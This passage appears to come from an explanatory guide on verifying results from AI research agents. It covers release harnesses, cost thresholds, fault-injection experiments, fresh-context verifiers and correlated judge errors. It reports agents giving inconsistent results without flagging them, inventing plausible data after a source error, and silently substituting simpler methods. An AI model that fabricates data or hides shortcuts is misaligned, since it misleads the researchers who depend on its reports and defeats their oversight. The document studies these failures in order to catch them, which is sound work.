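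No log can preserve a closed model after the company withdraws it. A colleague could still rerun the student's peak fits, because the tools run without the model, but she couldn't query the same model again or test the reason it gave. If the model's replies are themselves the data, as when it classifies 500 images, she couldn't rerun that step and would have only the stored answers. A laboratory that expects to need such a step again in five years should use an open model and archive its weights along with the software that runs it.

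## Checking results before they are released

A run can finish without an error, leave a complete record, give the same number on every replay and still be wrong. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) gave CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, 18 tasks in astrophysics. One task was to use measurements of supernovae to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. Those measurements can't determine the rate without an independent measure of distance, because a different expansion rate has the same effect on the data as a different intrinsic brightness. A reliable agent would point this out. On the four research-style tasks, CMBAgent often produced physically inconsistent results without reporting a problem.

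A laboratory therefore also needs a release check, a decision after the computation finishes about whether anyone may use the result.

### From a failed check to a retraction

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, describe a release harness, which is software around a workflow's DAG that decides which outputs people may use. Suppose the student's workflow has two outputs, the exponent and the average wavelength of the peak. The exponent depends on the spectra and on a file of laser powers, while the wavelength depends only on the spectra. The harness would handle them like this:

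1. Before the run, the laboratory writes a contract that fixes the outputs, their tolerances, the mandatory and optional checks, the permitted repairs and a budget. Neither the harness nor a language model can loosen a tolerance later to let a result pass.
2. The harness runs the mandatory checks on each new version of a file or number. If a check fails or can't run, the harness blocks that version.
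3. It follows the arrows of the DAG forward and blocks everything computed from the faulty version. If the laser powers are wrong, the student can't use the exponent, but she can still use the wavelength.
4. It tries to recover by rerunning the step, switching to an approved alternative, repairing the step or recomputing from corrected inputs. Each attempt creates a new version, and the harness keeps the old one.
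5. If a result passes the mandatory checks but may still be wrong, the harness can add validators, which are optional checks at extra cost.
6. Before release, it examines the whole chain again for altered files, outdated versions and unresolved faults. It lists the approved versions in a manifest and withholds the rest.
7. If evidence against a released result arrives later, the harness records a retraction.

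In one development run, the workflow used a table from a published study to compare ways of finding genetic variants, including how far beyond each target region the software should search. The researchers had swapped two labels in the working copy of the table. All seven steps still passed their mandatory checks, and the draft report favoured 50 base pairs over 100, with average scores of 0.284 and 0.247. The error came to light only when somebody sent a correction to the table. The harness then invalidated the table and the six results built on it, and recomputed everything. With the labels corrected, the new report favoured 100 base pairs over 50, by 0.269 to 0.262.

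Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ControlA*, had already proposed a more general scheme of detection, containment and recovery to keep an agent's false output from spreading unnoticed through a workflow and corrupting later results. The scheme combines monitoring of the workflow with safeguards on the agent itself. Both rely on provenance records, because containing a fault requires knowing which results depend on it. *ControlA* is a conceptual framework and doesn't establish how well any particular release rule works, whereas Acharya and colleagues tested several such rules.

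### Deriving the release threshold

Some of those rules use an estimate of $p$, the probability that a result is invalid. Let $\lambda_W$ be the cost of ending up without a valid result, and $\lambda_I$ the additional harm of releasing an invalid one. Withholding always costs $\lambda_W$. Releasing costs nothing if the result is valid. If it is invalid, the researcher pays both costs, because she has a harmful wrong answer and still lacks a right one. The expected costs are

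$$L(\text{withhold}) = \lambda_W, \qquad L(\text{release}) = (\lambda_I + \lambda_W)\,p$$

Releasing is cheaper when

$$p < p^* = \frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_I + \lambda_W}$$

Suppose withholding a result carries a loss of 1 and releasing an invalid one carries a loss of 10, which is 9 more. The harness should then withhold a result if its probability of being invalid is above $1/(9+1) = 0.1$. Releasing a result with a 5% chance of being invalid has an expected loss of 0.5, so the harness should release it. At 20% the expected loss is 2, so the harness should withhold it. Acharya and colleagues used a loss of 30 for withholding and an additional loss of 150 for an invalid release, which give a threshold of 1/6.

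A validator can change the decision. Suppose the student's exponent has a 20% chance of being invalid, and a validator catches 80% of invalid results and never rejects a valid one. The result will pass 84% of the time, and a passing result has a $0.04/0.84 \approx 4.8\%$ chance of being invalid, which is below the threshold. The expected loss with validation is $0.16 \times 1 + 0.84 \times 10 \times 0.048 \approx 0.56$, compared with 1 for withholding the result without validation. The validator is therefore worth running if running it adds less than about 0.44 to the expected loss.

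Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, but their size affects whether checking seems worthwhile. An early version of the harness had the same threshold of 1/6 but set the cost of withholding at 2, almost the same as the cost of a validator (1.98). It never validated anything in trial data and released nothing in the final test.

The threshold also assumes that the estimate of $p$ is right. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study of gates that relied on a model's own confidence. Gates with thresholds set from a single best estimate missed the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. The safer method required a lower bound on accuracy, measured on data like those the gates would handle in use. For the student, an estimate of 8% shouldn't count as below 10% if the uncertainty runs from 3% to 20%.

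### A test with injected faults

Acharya and colleagues tested the harness on two workflows, the table of genetic variant-finding methods and a standard model of an epidemic. Each workflow had seven steps, including a shared step that fed two branches, and each branch ended in an output. Each release policy ran on the same 60 held-out instances, which had 120 outputs in total. The instances included clean runs, harmless changes such as new units, errors in one branch, outdated inputs, errors in the shared step and corrections that arrived late. A separate program afterwards checked the results against the correct answers.

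Injected faults affected 55 of the 120 outputs. A policy scores a valid output only if it releases the output and doesn't later retract it:

| Policy | Valid outputs | Invalid outputs released | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.00 |
| Stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.50 |
| Repair by fixed rules, without validators | 83 | 37 | 11.07 |
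| Repair, with risk estimated from the output alone | 51 | 0 | 15.80 |
| Repair, with risk also estimated from earlier steps | 100 | 0 | 19.65 |
| Repair, with validators placed at random | 101 | 3 | 21.76 |
| Repair, and validate every candidate | 112 | 0 | 25.17 |

The first two policies ran every check but couldn't repair anything, so they were safe but lost a lot of good work. Fixed rules recovered more outputs but also released 37 invalid ones. Those rules were supposed to call validators when a mandatory check came within half of its tolerance, but this never happened, so they are a weak comparison for the risk-based policies. Validating every candidate is a fairer comparison. Acharya and colleagues added it after seeing the first results, and it released no invalid output.

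The harness ran 248 validators instead of 359 (31% fewer) when its risk estimates included earlier steps. It still released nothing invalid, but it also released 12 fewer valid outputs. A laboratory may as well run every validator if they take seconds, but losing some valid results may be acceptable if each one needs a day on a supercomputer.

The risk model wasn't very good at identifying invalid results. It ranked a random invalid candidate as riskier than a random valid one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Placing roughly the same number of validators at random let three invalid outputs through, but 60 instances are too few to show whether the model's choices were better. The version that used only the output itself did badly on the table workflow, where it released 2 of 60 outputs and withheld even the clean ones. At steps without an available validator, its risk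 estimate stayed above the threshold, so it stopped without releasing an output.

When a late correction referred to a step, the harness retracted every released result that depended on that step, including results it had already rebuilt on a replacement. The risk-based policy lost six valid outputs this way, and the policy of validating everything lost seven. Attaching the correction to a particular version would prevent these losses.

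Adding a language model to the harness produced no measurable improvement. Acharya and colleagues let three open models choose repairs from a fixed menu and review each release. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.2 produced exactly the same releases as the harness without a model. Gemma 3 reduced the number of valid outputs under the best risk-based policy from 100 to 84. Two commercial models tested later, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, made the same choices as Llama and Mistral.

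This is weaker evidence against language models than it sounds, because the harness showed the reviewer only candidates without unresolved faults, and the reviewer's instructions were to approve such candidates. It approved all 846, of which 132 were invalid. A model that could open the data and run its own tests might have caught some of the invalid ones.

### Why injected faults may be easier to catch

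The result of zero invalid releases depends on the faults the researchers chose. The same team designed the faults and the validators. It included a single-branch error in the benchmark only if at least one optional check would detect it, and every injected fault had an approved repair that would bring all the outputs back within tolerance. Real faults may escape every check or have no approved repair that fully corrects the outputs.

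Validation could have missed faults in the first version of the student's peak-fitting tool. Its developers would probably have written the same wrong guesses about her method into the contract, and a validator based on that contract would have passed every result. Similarly, the program that judged validity in the test used the same task specification and transcribed table as the workflow, so it would have missed errors in either one.

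The sample is also small. None of the 106 outputs released by the best risk-based policy was invalid, but even if those outputs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.8%. They came from 16 groups of related cases, and treating each group as a single trial raises that limit to 17%. All the table cases came from one published study. Acharya and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and don't treat either workflow as typical of science. The experiment is stronger evidence for containing faults and running validators than for any particular failure rate.

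### A verifier with a fresh context

Ordinary code can check a tolerance, but it can't easily notice that an agent replaced a difficult simulation with a simpler one. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concentrates on this kind of failure. It lists three recurring forms:

- The agent reads the right documentation but doesn't use it in the code.
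- A data source returns an error, and the agent invents plausible data.
- The agent switches to a simplified method without telling anyone.

Its harness has four parts. Scientific programs run in containers with fixed versions. Cloud computers provide enough power to run a simulation at the intended resolution, which removes one reason to simplify it. A log records every action. A verifier starts with a fresh context, and the laboratory can choose the verifier's model separately from the model that did the work.

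The case studies reproduce published work on an optical component, the cooling of a data centre and the effects of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Even across such different fields, three cases are too few to show how often the verifier would miss a fabricated number.

A fresh context helps because the original conversation contains the first model's assumptions and its reasons for them. A verifier that reads "I used a Lorentzian because the peak is narrow" may accept the explanation. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on programming tasks, testing 17 ways of checking the work of seven models. In four of these methods, a separate critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, started with a fresh context, ran its own tests and returned its findings to the agent for repair.

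The critic raised average accuracy by 5.9–9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9–6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. Total cost rose by at most 25%. Other methods rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and made it recheck its own work. These cost 48–76% more than no checking, and the best of them gained about 6 points on each benchmark.

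One success involved translating a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The agent's tests passed, but the critic found an error by running a new one, a subtraction with a negative result. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original program would have left out, which broke the file format. Even with a critic, the agents failed more than a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

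Showing the critic the agent's full history increased the gains on Terminal-Bench, made little consistent difference on SWE-bench and reduced the gains on a set of visual tasks. It also made the critic 29–43% more expensive. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default. A scientific verifier would also need the raw data and the written method.

The software around the verifier matters as much as the choice of model. *Veritas* (2026), a study of systems that write checks for agents' work, reports that the same model's score for verifier quality on one benchmark ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 depending on the software used.

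### When two models share a mistake

A second model is an independent check only if it tends to be right when the first model is wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far a panel of nine models fell short of this. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\bar\rho = 0.391$. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

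$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. At the same correlation, two models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a lower average correlation of 0.21 in its main panel, but its ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

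Similar training may not be the only reason models make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of model, built to make decisions, and both made errors in the same places. Possible causes include unstated conventions and overly literal reading, though the data can't separate them. Switching models won't supply a convention that the task leaves out.

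Some evidence, however, suggests that a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. But even a small overlap can be greater than chance. If two models each made independent errors on 10% of items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one got wrong.

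Choosing a verifier from another developer is sensible, partly because model judges favoured answers from models with a related origin in research cited by *Pramana* (2026). But a verifier from the same developer can still help. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen critic's largest average gain on Terminal-Bench, about 15 points, was for another Qwen model, though the same pair gained only about 1 point on SWE-bench.

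How a verifier checks a result probably matters more than who made the verifier. Asking a second model whether the student's analysis looks right mostly tests whether both models find the same things plausible. A better check adds evidence that the first model didn't produce. *GradAgent* (2026), a system that simulates how physical systems lose energy, runs its audits in separate contexts and tests its programs on equations with exact solutions. Running the student's analysis on artificial spectra would expose a coding error even if both models had missed it when reading the text. This test wouldn't settle a choice between two defensible methods, since opposing analyses of the same data can both pass a competent review.

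In the earlier calculation, a validator that caught 80% of invalid results reduced the risk from 20% to 4.8%, below the 10% threshold for release. If a second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first and catches only 30%, its approval reduces the risk to $0.14/0.94 \approx 15\%$, and the student should still withhold the exponent.

A laboratory can test a verifier by giving it results known to be wrong and counting how many it approves. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), work on agent software often requires independent verifiers but doesn't report how often they accept defects they didn't create. Real mistakes make better test cases than invented ones, because nobody designed them to suit the checks. The student already has seven real mistakes from the wrong guesses in the first version of her tool. She could give the verifier her written method and see how many of the seven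 it finds.
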